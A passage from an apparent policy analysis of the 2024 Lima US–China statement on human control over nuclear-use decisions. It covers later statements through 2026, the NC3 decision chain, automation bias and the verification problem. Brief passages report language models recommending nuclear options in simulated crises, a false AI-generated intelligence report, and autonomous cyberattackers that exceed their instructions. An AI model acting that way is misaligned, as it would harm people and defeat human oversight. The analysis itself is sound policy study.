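The Western formula covers the steps before and after the decision. "Informing" includes the warning and assessment that reach a leader, and "executing" includes the transmission of the order and the launch. The Lima sentence covers only the decision. It is not publicly known whether the Americans proposed the longer version to China and had to give it up.

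The United States did not always push for a statement on human control of nuclear weapons. In February 2023, the State Department included one in the first version of its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a list of principles it invited other governments to endorse. The version it opened for endorsement that November, about two weeks before the Woodside summit, had no nuclear clause.

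On 2 May 2024, Paul Dean, an arms control official at the State Department, told reporters that the United States, Britain and France had committed to human control of nuclear weapons and that Washington would welcome similar statements from China and Russia. The Geneva meeting took place twelve days later, and neither the American nor the Chinese readout mentions nuclear weapons.

In September 2024, South Korea hosted a summit in Seoul on responsible AI in the military domain. The summit's non-binding Blueprint for Action included the full formula, with the words on informing and executing nuclear decisions. About sixty governments endorsed it. China sent a delegation but did not endorse the document, although it had endorsed the text of the previous summit, held in The Hague in 2023, which had no nuclear clause.

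The clause is therefore a plausible reason for the refusal, but so are the length of the Seoul document and the fact that American allies hosted both summits. The Chinese foreign ministry gave no detailed reason, saying only that its delegation had explained China's principles and that China remained open to working with others.

Two months after China's refusal in Seoul, Xi accepted the short version. According to Nover (2024), in *China says no to AI-powered nukes* (GZERO Media), China had reportedly resisted any talks on nuclear arms for months before that. At the briefing in Lima, a reporter described the Seoul document as a ban on using AI in nuclear launches and asked Sullivan how Beijing had gone from refusing it to making the agreement. The document in fact called for human control and involvement and did not prohibit the use of AI. Sullivan said that he could not speak for Chinese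 decision-making. He told another questioner, "We did not have this agreement at Woodside," and left the reporters "to fill in the gaps".

The texts suggest part of the reason China accepted the Lima sentence but not the Seoul document. The Lima sentence required less of China because it does not cover the warning systems and communications around the decision to use nuclear weapons. Xi also agreed to it directly with the American president, as an equal, rather than joining a list of countries endorsing a document that others had drafted. He may have seen it as an easy courtesy to a president about to leave office, though nothing in the public record confirms that.

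The United States also wrote the principle into its own rules. In October 2024, the Biden administration issued a national security memorandum on AI, which Nover reported explicitly prohibited using AI to get around existing protocols for launching nuclear weapons. Congress's annual defence authorisation act, which Biden signed on 23 December 2024, five weeks after Lima, makes it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human action to carry out a president's decision on nuclear weapons.

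The statute was therefore not a source of the Lima sentence, but it is the most durable American version of the idea, because a new president can withdraw a memorandum or rewrite a posture review but cannot repeal an act of Congress. However, it covers how a decision is carried out more clearly than the information the president bases it on, and Congress set no penalty for violating it.

### What Sullivan claimed for it

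Sullivan presented the sentence to reporters that evening. According to the White House transcript, he called it the first statement of its kind by the United States and China and said "you need to start somewhere, basic principles, and build from there". He described a long-term risk that two nuclear powers with advanced AI might be unable to agree on "basically anything" in either field, but he did not believe there was any imminent risk that someone would hand control of nuclear weapons to AI.

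On this account, the sentence was valuable because it showed that the two governments could agree at all. That is a reasonable case for a first step, but it depends heavily on further steps, and Sullivan was careful not to promise any. Asked whether he was hinting at arms control, he replied that arms control concerns how many weapons a country has and where it deploys them. He described the Lima sentence instead as nuclear risk reduction, which he said covers all the practices for avoiding mistakes and miscalculation. He added that responsible nuclear powers had an obligation to work towards further steps, and that whether China took any was up to China.

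Sullivan was less careful about the status of the text. He told reporters twice that the presidents had agreed, and said the readout would present the sentence "as an agreement". In the published readout, they "affirmed the need" to maintain human control, which is the language of a declaratory statement. Sullivan may have thought the difference was unimportant, but it would matter to a lawyer or to an official trying to hold Beijing to the sentence later.

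A reporter also asked whether he had any assurance that Trump would carry out the agreement. "No, obviously not," he replied, adding that the incoming administration would make its own decisions. Biden could not have bound his successor with any political commitment, but a promise to do something specific by a particular date would have forced the new administration to keep it or visibly drop it. The Lima sentence contained no such promise, so Trump's officials could let it lapse without announcing anything.

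### The principle after Lima

In November 2025, the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee voted by 115 to 8, with 44 abstentions, for a resolution on the risks of integrating AI into nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). NC3 is the network of people, sensors, links and procedures through which a state orders and launches nuclear weapons. The resolution called for human control and oversight of these systems, but the United States and Russia voted against it, and China did not vote in favour.

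Neither country had necessarily gone back on the Lima sentence. Nuclear-armed states often oppose texts drafted by governments that want to abolish nuclear weapons, and this one covered the whole NC3 system, not only the decision to use the weapons. But neither country took the opportunity to endorse human control in a forum that Beijing regards as the proper place for global rules on AI. Neither endorsed the declaration of the next summit after Seoul's, held in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. The United States had backed that process in 2024 but had now joined China in staying outside it.

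The texts from bilateral US–China contacts in 2026 do not address human control of nuclear weapons. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), which reports what the leaders agreed in Beijing that May, covers the new dialogue on AI but does not mention nuclear weapons.

At the White House in September, Xi did speak of human control. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) contrasted his call for safeguards with Trump's resistance to curbs on AI. Stan's *‘Always under human control’* (2026), on the technology site The Next Web, described a Chinese readout in which Xi told Trump that the two sides could jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI.

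China's call for AI to remain always under human control predates the Lima sentence, so repeating it does not reaffirm Lima. The call appeared in the Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, before China had accepted any such language on nuclear weapons. In Chinese statements the phrase applies to AI of every kind, including chatbots, so the United States cannot learn from it who may order a nuclear launch.

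### Shenzhen, 19 November 2026

The joint declaration that Trump, Xi and Putin approved in Shenzhen was an obvious place to put the principle of human control in writing, since it had a paragraph on nuclear weapons and Dean had asked both China and Russia for such a pledge in 2024. The version in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) has four numbered points, on UN reform, fuel supplies, international courts and nuclear war. It does not mention AI or who decides to use nuclear weapons. The promised dialogue on nuclear risks might take up the question, but Croucher (2026), in the Newsweek commentary *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*, pointed out that the dialogue had no venue or agenda.

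What did emerge came from Bessent's interview with CNBC the next day. He put the agreement on military decisions in three ways, and they are not equivalent:

- humans should "always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes";
- SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions";
- "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

Taken literally, Bessent's opening formula applies to every military decision in which AI plays a part, down to a drone's choice of route. The other two apply only to major actions, and he did not explain what makes an action major. In the opening formula the machine makes the decision with some human involvement, whereas the Lima sentence gives humans control of the decision. A person who approves a machine's recommendation without time to examine it is involved, but it is much harder to argue that they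 are in control.

The Shenzhen agreement would cover a nuclear launch, which is a major military action on any reading, but its requirement is weaker than the one Biden and Xi had affirmed. Bessent did not make this connection. According to Anews' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026), he mentioned nuclear weapons separately, describing a "very robust discussion" on containing their growth.

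Others' remarks only partly support him. Frudd (2026) reports in an Epoch Times article, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*, that Trump told reporters at the White House that he and Xi had agreed on some "joint guardrails". Trump spoke to Fox News of "moderate regulations for safety purposes". Neither remark mentions weapons. The newspaper asked the White House for more about the agreement but had received no answer by publication.

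On the Chinese side, there is only Xi's general call to keep AI under human control, which the Brazilian news magazine Veja quotes from Xinhua in *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*. This is the formula used in 2023 and during the September visit. Xi could have said it without agreeing to anything about military operations, or he could have agreed to Bessent's version in the meeting and left his officials to publish the general one. Outsiders cannot tell which. The United States can therefore cite a published Chinese text on nuclear weapons but none on the rest of military AI, which the Chinese government had already left out of its account of Lima.

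Bessent named the agreement among the trip's main achievements and said it had "nothing to do with competition" between the two countries in AI. Their armed forces are competing in AI, however. On 30 September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the American military's use of AI and drones. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that China's armed forces want AI so that they can decide faster than an opponent. He thought that without clear limits on which decisions humans must make, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations.

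## What human control of a nuclear decision covers

The Lima sentence applies to "the decision to use nuclear weapons", which is one step in a sequence that begins with a sensor and ends with a missile crew. The sequence is roughly the same in the United States and China, and AI could do some of the work at every step.

| Step | What AI could do | Would that breach the Lima sentence? |
|---|---|---|
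| Satellites and radars detect a launch | Separate real launches from sunlight, clouds and faults | No |
| Analysts assess whether an attack is under way | Combine the readings of several sensors into one verdict | No |
| Planners prepare options | Draft, compare and rank them | No |
| The leader decides | Recommend an option, or choose one | Only if it chooses |
| Staff authenticate the order and send it | Find a working communications route, or issue an order itself | Only if it issues the order |
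| Crews check the order and launch | Replace the crew | Probably not, if a leader gave the order |

### What is known of each step

The United States watches for missiles with infrared satellites, which detect the heat of a rocket motor, and with radars, which track the missile later in its flight. Its armed forces follow a rule called dual phenomenology, which requires two different sources of information to confirm an incoming missile before a retaliatory launch. China now has both kinds of sensor but probably does not follow this rule, according to *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* (Richter and Tom, 2026), an article in the Jamestown Foundation's China Brief.

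Chinese researchers hope software can do much of the sorting of sensor data. Richter and Tom cite papers by researchers tied to the Chinese military on filtering false alarms out of satellite data. Others concern data fusion, in which a program, often using machine learning, combines readings from several sensors into a single assessment. These research papers don't show what China has deployed.

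American officials also want AI at this stage. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, argued in ChinaTalk's published conversation *Nukes and AI* that AI has to be "throughout our NC3 complex" because it will greatly improve early warning. He helped to write the American position, which concerns the president's decision, and he thinks people misstate it when they describe it as a ban on AI in NC3.

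The best public evidence on using AI to prepare options is American. General Anthony Cotton, the head of US Strategic Command, told the Senate in March 2025 that his command would use AI to "enable and accelerate human decision-making". Software that does this but leaves the choice to a person is called decision support. Saalman (2026) quotes this testimony in *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems*, a survey for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). She found that China's army had bought from a company that advertises an automated decision-making platform, but the purchase is not evidence that the army uses the platform in nuclear planning.

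Progress may be slower than these plans suggest. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (War on the Rocks, 2026), Paul Scharre and Michael Depp describe nuclear operations as a lower priority in the Pentagon's adoption of AI. The Pentagon has used AI for intelligence analysis and planning in Iran, and has made some use of it for the cybersecurity of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3).

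At least on paper, only one person in each country can authorise the use of nuclear weapons. In the United States it is the president. In China it is Xi, as chairman of the Central Military Commission, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*. The same article argues that authoritarian leaders are the least likely to hand this decision to anyone or anything else. That is a fair point about AI making the decision, but it doesn't cover AI that informs the leader who makes it.

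Less is publicly known about what happens after the decision. According to a report for the US Air Force's China Aerospace Studies Institute, which Saalman cites, a Chinese nuclear order would most likely go straight from the commission to the launch units, bypassing the regional joint commands. Saalman lists radio receivers, aircrew terminals and the president's conference-call system among the US equipment that might use AI. If software transmits an order without changing it, the person who gave the order still made the decision.

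The Lima sentence is weakest at the last step, because a human has still made the decision if a president orders a launch and a program fires the missiles without a crew. Crews matter because they can notice that an order is invalid, or refuse it. The American wording of 2022 would protect their role, since it also covers carrying out the president's decision. Cotton repeated that wording in his testimony. But the Trump administration published no nuclear posture review in 2025, and Saalman could not establish whether the wording is still policy, although nobody has explicitly withdrawn it.

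### Minutes to decide

A leader's control over a nuclear decision depends partly on the time available to make it, and China appears to be shortening that time. For decades it kept a small nuclear force and planned to retaliate after absorbing an attack. Under launch on warning, a country fires when its sensors report incoming missiles, before they land. The Pentagon's annual report to Congress, *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025), calls the Chinese version "early warning counterstrike" and judges that China probably made progress towards it in 2024.

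The evidence includes China's launch of two more satellites that probably carry infrared sensors. These satellites can reportedly detect a long-range missile within 90 seconds of launch and get an alert to a command centre within three to four minutes. Large radars can then corroborate the alert. In December 2024, Chinese forces fired several intercontinental missiles in quick succession from a training centre, as a counterstrike from silos would require. The Pentagon also thought that China had loaded more than 100 silos with missiles meant for such a counterstrike. SIPRI later gave a higher estimate, that China had loaded hundreds by January 2026, according to Defence Industry Europe's *SIPRI says nuclear-armed states are expanding and modernising arsenals* (2026).

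These assessments come from a rival and are full of "probably" and "likely", but the times they give allow a rough calculation. A missile from the American Midwest needs about 30 minutes to reach China. If the alert arrives at minute four, and China needs five to ten minutes to send an order and launch its silo missiles, 16 to 21 minutes remain for analysts to assess the warning, for someone to find and brief Xi, and for Xi to decide. If a submarine fired from close enough to cut the flight to 15 minutes, one to six minutes would remain. The United States has faced the same time pressure for decades because it keeps the option of launching its silo missiles while under attack.

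A country in this position has to choose whether it fears false negatives, which are real attacks that the system misses, more than false positives, which are alarms with no attack behind them. Richter and Tom report a 2018 analysis of 904 Chinese technical writings on AI in which the writers, unlike American military analysts, worried mainly about false negatives. They add that a director at a Rocket Force research academy won official praise for removing security measures that slowed command and control. They infer that China prefers technical remedies for false alarms, such as better software, over procedures that take time.

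Some Chinese analysts expect AI to give leaders more time to decide by speeding up the steps before the decision. That is possible, but if planners come to count on the minutes saved, they may use them for a later launch deadline or a faster launch, leaving the leader no better off. SIPRI noted that the 2022 joint paper by the United States, Britain and France endorsed procedures that give leaders "sufficient time" in a crisis to gather information and weigh courses of action, whereas the Lima sentence does not mention time.

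### Automation bias

People tend to trust a machine's output even when they have better evidence against it, which psychologists call automation bias. It leads them to miss things because the machine did not flag them, or to do something wrong because the machine recommended it.

In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick showed that people may rely on a computer even when they have more reliable information in front of them. Students in a simulated flying task watched gauges and responded to events. Some worked unaided, while others had a computer that monitored the gauges and told them what to do. The researchers told them that the gauges were completely reliable but the computer was not. When the computer failed to flag an event, the students using it responded correctly about 59 per cent of the time, against 97 per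 cent for those without it. When it gave a wrong instruction, students followed it in about 65 per cent of cases, although the gauges contradicted it.

Students are a poor substitute for officers with years of training, but a larger experiment used a task closer to military work. For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, sometimes with advice from an AI system. People who knew least about AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most. The subjects were still members of the public, and nobody can run the experiment on a president during a real missile attack. If the pattern holds for leaders, though, those who have had a few briefings on AI are the most likely to rely on it too much.

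Both studies suggest that having a person present is weak protection if that person has no independent evidence or no time to look at it. The Perry World House project on AI and nuclear risk argues that AI's military consequences depend more on how organisations absorb it into training and routine than on what any one model can do.

### Five cases

In June 1980 a faulty computer chip made American warning displays show a large Soviet missile attack. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system misidentified sunlight as American missile launches, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported the warning as a false alarm. A Chinese expert cited both incidents in the armed forces' newspaper in 2021 as reasons not to automate retaliation. An AI system could produce the same kind of error. A leader who launched because of it would not have broken the Lima sentence, since a human would still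 have made the decision.

The American two-sensor rule exists for this case, and data fusion can weaken it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that satellites and radars each give a false alarm on one day in a thousand, independently of each other. Both would be wrong on the same day about once in a million days, or once in 2,700 years. If one program combines their data into a single assessment, a fault in that program can cause a false alarm by itself. If such a fault occurs on one day in a thousand, the false alarm comes roughly every three years. Real sensors are not fully independent and staff would catch many errors, so the true gap is smaller. Richter and Tom acknowledge that fusion also reduces the effect of noise in any one sensor. They worry that hurried operators would accept a confident combined assessment without asking whether two separate systems agree.

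Next, suppose the warning is genuine, software gives the leader a ranked list of responses, and the leader has six minutes to choose. Human planners have prepared menus of nuclear options since the Cold War, and leaders have never had time to devise their own. With software, it may be harder to find out why one option ranks first or what the program left out. The list would comply with the Lima sentence, but whether the leader controls the outcome depends on the minimum conditions in the European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration*. Decision-makers must know which assessments came from AI, be able to challenge the assumptions and confidence levels behind them, and have the authority and time to disregard them. The leader would have the authority, but six minutes is probably too little time.

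A leader who approves whatever the system recommends is harder to classify. *Meaningful human control and AI-enabled warfare*, by the Canadian disarmament group Project Ploughshares, reports broad agreement that merely approving a machine's suggestions does not count as "meaningful" control. The Lima sentence does not include the word "meaningful", however, so a government could point to the approval as proof that a human decided. An outsider would struggle to prove otherwise even with a recording of the conversation, because it would not show whether the leader would have rejected bad advice.

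In another case, a leader decides in advance that missiles will launch if sensors detect nuclear explosions and nobody answers from the capital. The leader would have set the rule, but the sensors would trigger the launch. On the ordinary meaning of "control over the decision to use", a fully automatic version breaches the Lima sentence, although a defender would argue that a human made the decision earlier. This is the only one of the five cases where the sentence imposes a real constraint. The best-known similar system is the Soviet Union's Perimeter, or Dead Hand. Most published accounts of it describe officers in a bunker who make the final launch, and passing authority to a person in that way is compatible with human control. Richter and Tom think it unlikely that China maintains automated retaliation. The argument for such a system was weaker in Washington in the 1980s, as it is now,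 because the United States had more ways of surviving a first strike.

Finally, an AI system might launch a cyberattack on the other side's NC3. The sentence would not apply, because nobody would have used a nuclear weapon. But a country whose warning network fails cannot tell whether it is seeing a malfunction or the start of a nuclear strike. The Pentagon expects that China's first cyberattacks in a war would probably include the American military's command, communications and surveillance systems, some of which also carry nuclear warnings. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution has pointed out that an autonomous attacker could malfunction, exceed its instructions or come under someone else's control. The victim might not be able to tell whether the attack was accidental or ordered.

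### Proposals to define the term

Sisson's argument appeared in September 2026 in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*, alongside a Chinese view by Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University. Both had taken part in an unofficial dialogue that Brookings and Tsinghua University have run since 2019. According to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, Sisson proposed that only humans should have the authority to start an AI-enabled cyberattack by either country on the other's nuclear command, control and communications systems or strategically important infrastructure.

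Jiang wanted explicit red lines barring AI from independently deciding to use nuclear weapons and from autonomously attacking nuclear command systems. He also called for a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two countries could not use the same words to justify different degrees of machine autonomy. The first red line would turn the Lima sentence into a prohibition that names AI. The second would cover cyberattacks, which the Lima sentence does not mention. Neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals.

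Jiang's worry has a basis in the dialogue's history. Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* explains that the American and Chinese experts needed two lists of terms, one by each team, so that each could learn what the other meant. By October 2025 they had not agreed on a joint version. Modern Diplomacy's *Preventing Blind Trust* (2025) reports that the Chinese side had begun to spell out "meaningful human control", but the American list did not include the term.

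American officials have reasons for avoiding the term "human control" for conventional weapons. The Pentagon instead requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In October 2023 the International Security Advisory Board, which advises the State Department, urged the United States to resist "human control" because it implies "direct supervision to the point of impact". Armed forces have for decades fired guided missiles with their own seekers, which have no such supervision. The government does use "control" for nuclear weapons. Saalman notes that this distinction is awkward when the same bomber or missile can carry either kind of warhead.

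China's wording has also changed. Since 2021, Beijing has called for human control of "relevant weapon systems" without specifying which. The Lima statement was more precise about nuclear weapons. Saalman found that a Chinese white paper on arms control from November 2025 went back to "relevant weapons systems" and did not repeat the nuclear wording. Its English text also introduced the phrase "human primacy". The white paper doesn't contradict the Lima statement, but it was an obvious opportunity to repeat it.

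Saalman therefore suggests that talks start by comparing what AI does in particular systems, such as guiding a missile, combining sensor data or planning maintenance. Official positions in both countries are vague or changing, but technical, media and industry reports describe these functions. Comparing them could show at which points each country believes a human is in control, and the two sides could discuss radar software before agreeing on a philosophical term. The weakness of this approach is the quality of the evidence, since many of the Chinese entries in her survey describe what AI could add to a weapon rather than what it is known to do there.

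Jovana Davidovic, a researcher at the Peace Research Institute Oslo, similarly argues that most proposals in the debate rely on vague calls for meaningful control or appropriate judgement. She wants human involvement classified by its purpose, its type and what it is directed at. Applied to NC3, this would separate the officer who checks a sensor to catch errors from the leader, who is also there to bear responsibility.

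### The case for leaving it vague

The strongest practical argument for the vague sentence is that no precise one exists. Pranay Vaddi, the senior arms control official on Biden's National Security Council, told ChinaTalk that the United States had spent a couple of years trying to get China to accept the vague one. He called the appearance of the same sentence in two readouts "a win" by the standards of US–China arms control, but declined to call it an agreement. According to SIPRI (2025), just over half of the nine nuclear-armed states have said explicitly that they intend to keep human control over decisions on nuclear use. Loose wording is easier for the others to adopt.

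A precise definition also has drawbacks for the governments. One that covered sensors would raise questions about how each side uses AI in its warning systems, which Vaddi described as a well-kept secret. A badly drafted definition could forbid useful software, such as a filter that prevents false alarms. And a list of banned functions might seem to permit every function it omitted.

Perry World House considers the argument that AI moves too fast to define overstated, because armed forces take years to absorb the technology. An agreement reached now would therefore govern capabilities that are still changing but not yet obsolete. It also accepts that governments want to keep their options open while a technology is new, which seems a better explanation for the vagueness than any difficulty in drafting.

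None of these arguments addresses Jiang's point. Two governments can affirm the same sentence while one trains its leader to question a warning and the other trains its leader to act on it. The vague version is of little use except as evidence of shared intent. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) therefore calls for agreements that turn the broad principle into operational safeguards.

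### The reading that could become a rule

"Meaningful" control requires that the leader understand the advice, doubt it where necessary and decide freely. A rule based on the leader's state of mind could not be checked. Of the European Leadership Network's conditions, a government could document that its displays label AI-generated assessments and could set a minimum time for consultation, but it could not document that a leader had really challenged the advice.

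In the reading that could become a rule, control is an act. The rule might be that no nuclear weapon may be launched unless a person with lawful authority orders it after the warning or attack that prompted the order, and that no software may issue, approve or execute a launch order by itself. This is a fair interpretation of the Lima sentence, though the last part goes slightly beyond it by protecting the launch crew's role. The rule depends on procedures and equipment, which a state can write down and perhaps demonstrate, even if they are hard to check from outside. It would forbid a sensor from triggering a launch but allow a leader to delegate authority to another person in case the capital is destroyed.

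US law already requires positive human action, and China probably has no automated retaliation, so the rule would change little for either country and prevent little that is likely to happen. Even if both complied fully, a false warning, a hurried decision by a leader or a cyberattack on NC3 would still be possible.

A requirement that two physically different sensors, assessed separately, confirm an attack before any launch would do more about false warnings, and it is precise. Richter and Tom list signs that would suggest China had something like it, including separate assessments for each type of sensor and fused verdicts that play only a supporting role, but they find few of these signs at present. The Lima sentence doesn't cover how a government informs the decision, so the two countries would have to agree on new wording. China would also have to accept a slower counterstrike after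 spending heavily to make it faster.

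## Why none of the three statements provided for verification

No negotiator for Biden or Xi is known to have proposed a rule as precise as confirmation by two separate sensors. Set against the five parts of a verified agreement, the three statements come out like this:

| Part of a verified agreement | Woodside, November 2023 | Geneva, May 2024 | Lima, November 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rule precise enough to check | Only the promise to hold talks | None | A rule, but too loose |
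| A declaration by each side | None | Spoken accounts of each side's measures, never published | None |
| Monitoring to test the declaration | None | None | None |
| A forum for settling doubts | The talks, once officials held them | One meeting, which Biden's officials never repeated | None |
| A consequence for breach | None | None | None |

Neither government appears to have explained in public why it left so much out. The evidence is therefore indirect and comes from the statements' wording, their timing, and what each side did on related subjects. Officials and scholars have suggested several compatible reasons, some of which apply to only one of the three statements.

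### No rule to check

Verification requires an obligation to check compliance against. The Woodside summit produced only a promise to hold talks, which needed no monitoring, and the Geneva talks produced no obligations.

A month after Geneva, China-US Focus' *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024) predicted that the two countries would not negotiate a formal AI treaty soon, and said that unilateral statements, even parallel ones, would be hard to verify and enforce. Five months later, the Lima sentence took this parallel form, appearing in separate US and Chinese readouts.

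The statements' wording is only a partial explanation, because the two governments chose it. The US government knew how to write a precise rule about advanced AI. Sixteen days before the Woodside summit, Biden had signed an executive order that required American developers to report any model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. In Geneva, the Americans could have suggested that both countries collect such reports, but there is no sign in either readout that they did. Even a precise rule does not guarantee verification. The Moscow Treaty limited deployed warheads to between 1,700 and 2,200 but included no means of checking compliance.

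The stated aim of the Geneva talks was to exchange views, and they produced no rule to verify. The Lima statement did contain a rule, but a loose one. Part of the reason is that China, according to Vaddi, Biden's arms control official, had been slow to accept even this vague version.

### First steps

Sullivan defended the Lima sentence as a basic principle to build on, and American officials thought of Geneva in a similar way. In June 2024 Nathaniel Fick, the US ambassador for cyberspace and digital policy, said Washington wanted to continue the dialogue. As an example of what might come next, he said the two governments could tell each other how they were aligning advanced AI systems with human values.

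There is some evidence of a sequence. A week after Geneva, Manoj Harjani of RSIS suggested that the next talks take up human control of nuclear weapons, and within six months the presidents had done so. Cold War history also offers some support. The 1963 hotline had no verification, but War on the Rocks links it to the 1987 agreement on the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which later carried New START's notifications. In 2013 the United States and Russia extended the centres' work to cyber crises. A channel without checks can therefore become part of a system of checks, although in that case it took more than two decades.

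The officials who called these first steps did not arrange the next ones. The Woodside summit also produced a working group on narcotics. Karman Lucero, a legal scholar at Yale, reports in Project Syndicate's *Managing the Sino-American AI Race* that by the following year cooperation between the two countries' police and intelligence agencies against fentanyl factories had begun to yield results. The summit set up no such group for AI, and the two governments held only one meeting on AI in the fourteen months that Biden had left. Under the UN principles of 1988, negotiators should address verification at the outset, but these negotiators postponed it. War on the Rocks warns that negotiating confidence-building measures can become an end in itself, and the Geneva channel looks like an example.

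The idea that the statements were a first step fits Woodside best, because leaders whose governments have never held talks on a subject can hardly be expected to agree on inspections. By the Lima meeting, Sullivan was describing a second step that others would have to take.

### Secrets worth more than the assurance

The most general explanation comes from *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman. An arms race costs both sides money and often leaves the balance between them about where it was, so both would gain from agreeing on the same balance with fewer weapons. States have seldom done so. Coe and Vaynman think the main obstacle is monitoring, because whatever lets one state confirm that its rival is complying may also help it attack that rival.

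Coe and Vaynman argue that two sides can reach a verified agreement only if each can be transparent enough to assure the other that it is keeping the agreement, without endangering its own security. They found this trade-off between transparency and security in Iraq's weapons programmes after the 1991 Gulf War, in the rivalries of the great powers between the world wars, and in the Cold War. They expected it to hinder today's great powers too.

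New START shows how a treaty can keep *a* low. Its inspectors needed to know how many reentry vehicles a missile carried, and the hosts could cover the vehicles so that inspectors could count them without seeing their design.

The Lima sentence would have been much harder to verify. To confirm that no software can launch a Chinese missile, an American inspector would need to know how an order travels from the Central Military Commission to a launch unit and which equipment authenticates it. The United States could use the same knowledge to cut those links at the start of a war. China also has the smaller force, with about 500 warheads against 3,708 for the United States in the January 2024 estimate that RSIS cites. A government that relies on part of a small arsenal surviving a first strike has good reason to hide how that arsenal is run. The United States has secrets here as well, including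 its use of AI in warning systems.

AI in general is an even harder case. *Dual Use Deception* (2023), by Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, argues that whether a technology with both civilian and military uses can be brought under arms control depends on how easily an outsider can tell the two uses apart and how deeply the technology is integrated into the wider economy and the armed forces. If the uses look alike, inspectors have to look closely, and if the technology is everywhere, close inspection exposes a great deal besides what they came to check. Agreements are least likely where both problems occur together.

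War on the Rocks argues that cheating on AI agreements is hard to detect and that states are unwilling to disclose their capabilities. The same model can write advertisements or search for flaws in a power company's software, and it runs on the same chips in either case.

Each government has since reacted to the other's requests for access much as Coe and Vaynman would predict. In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order that set up a classified test of models' cyber abilities. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, even the threshold is secret, because publishing it could reveal what the United States knows about cyber operations. Chinese researchers argue that nobody can assess a system's safety without access to it. Officials in Washington can easily take this argument for an attempt to obtain American technology. China has a similar fear.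 American rules of January 2026 require certain Nvidia chips to pass through the United States for testing before they go to Chinese buyers. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) reports that this requirement added to Chinese worries about tampering and hidden back doors.

The theory explains why a negotiation on verification would probably have failed, but the two governments never began one in 2023 or 2024, and there is no public sign that either proposed an inspection that the other refused. Secrecy also doesn't explain why they didn't take measures that would have revealed less. Each side could have published a paragraph on who must authorise a launch, as the United States largely has, without helping an attacker. So the trade-off is a good explanation for the lack of inspections behind the Lima sentence, but a poor one for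 the lack of a declaration.

### Nobody wanted to automate the launch

Verification is most useful when a party might gain by cheating. If both leaders already intended to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons for themselves, as Sullivan's remarks in Lima implied, the sentence required no change from them and neither had much reason to break it. This applies only to Lima, where it is probably the best explanation for why neither side seems to have asked for more.

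A government can be sure of its own intentions without knowing the other's. The Soviet Union built its Perimeter system in secret, and the American public learned of it only in 1993, when the nuclear specialist Bruce Blair described it. If Washington and Moscow had exchanged a sentence like Lima's in 1985, the United States would not have known how much of the Soviet launch sequence officers still controlled.

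The Lima sentence also rests on the assumption that the danger lies in a machine making the decision. War on the Rocks is more concerned about machines that inform the decision. It cites research in which some large language models, including China's DeepSeek, were more inclined to recommend nuclear options in simulated crises. It also refers to a false AI-generated intelligence report that nearly "started a war" between the United States and China in the spring of 2026, during the American operation against Iran. In a 2021 position paper on military AI, the Chinese government had already warned of deeper strategic miscalculation and damage to strategic trust. Both governments therefore had a reason to want assurance about warning systems and advice, which the Lima sentence leaves out.

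### Safety talks and chip controls

The two delegations came to Geneva with different agendas. According to China-US Focus, the Chinese delegates sought to reverse the tightening of those limits and proposed joint AI research and development projects. American officials described their policy as a "small yard" with a "high fence", meaning strict controls on a narrow set of technologies, but Beijing thought the controls covered far too many.

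Lucero gives the fullest account of the Chinese view by an American scholar. He writes that many Chinese experts on AI governance saw the American approach as disingenuous, or as a way to lock China into second place. The risks the Americans raised seemed abstract or distant to them, while the export controls were already hurting Chinese companies. China therefore resisted American efforts to discuss AI risks separately from the controls. The Americans wanted to keep them separate because they regarded the controls as a security measure to slow China's military use of AI, which would be pointless if China could have them lifted in return for promises. Singer records that Washington rejected a "chips for safety" deal in 2024, and he thought it should do so again in 2026.

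Such a deal would have been hard to verify because chips can be counted but safety measures can't be counted in the same way. The Fudan analysis calls chips the most "readily verifiable test of both sides' sincerity" in the AI dialogue. It cites a Reuters report that by May 2026 the US Commerce Department had approved purchases of Nvidia's H200 chip by about ten Chinese companies, up to 75,000 each, or at most some 750,000 in total, and that Nvidia had delivered none of them. No comparable figures could have been given for either country's safety measures. The United States would have had no way to check China's conduct under the deal, and could not have recalled the chips once it had handed them over. Since China was offered no chips, it had little reason to let the Americans check anything.

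This explains much of what went wrong in Geneva, but not the agreement in Lima. The United States still had its main chip controls in place in November 2024, and Xi agreed to the nuclear sentence anyway. Beijing would evidently accept a statement related to AI without getting chips in return, as long as the statement committed it to little. Whether it would also have accepted checks without chips is unknown, since nobody seems to have asked.

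### Offices without the right powers

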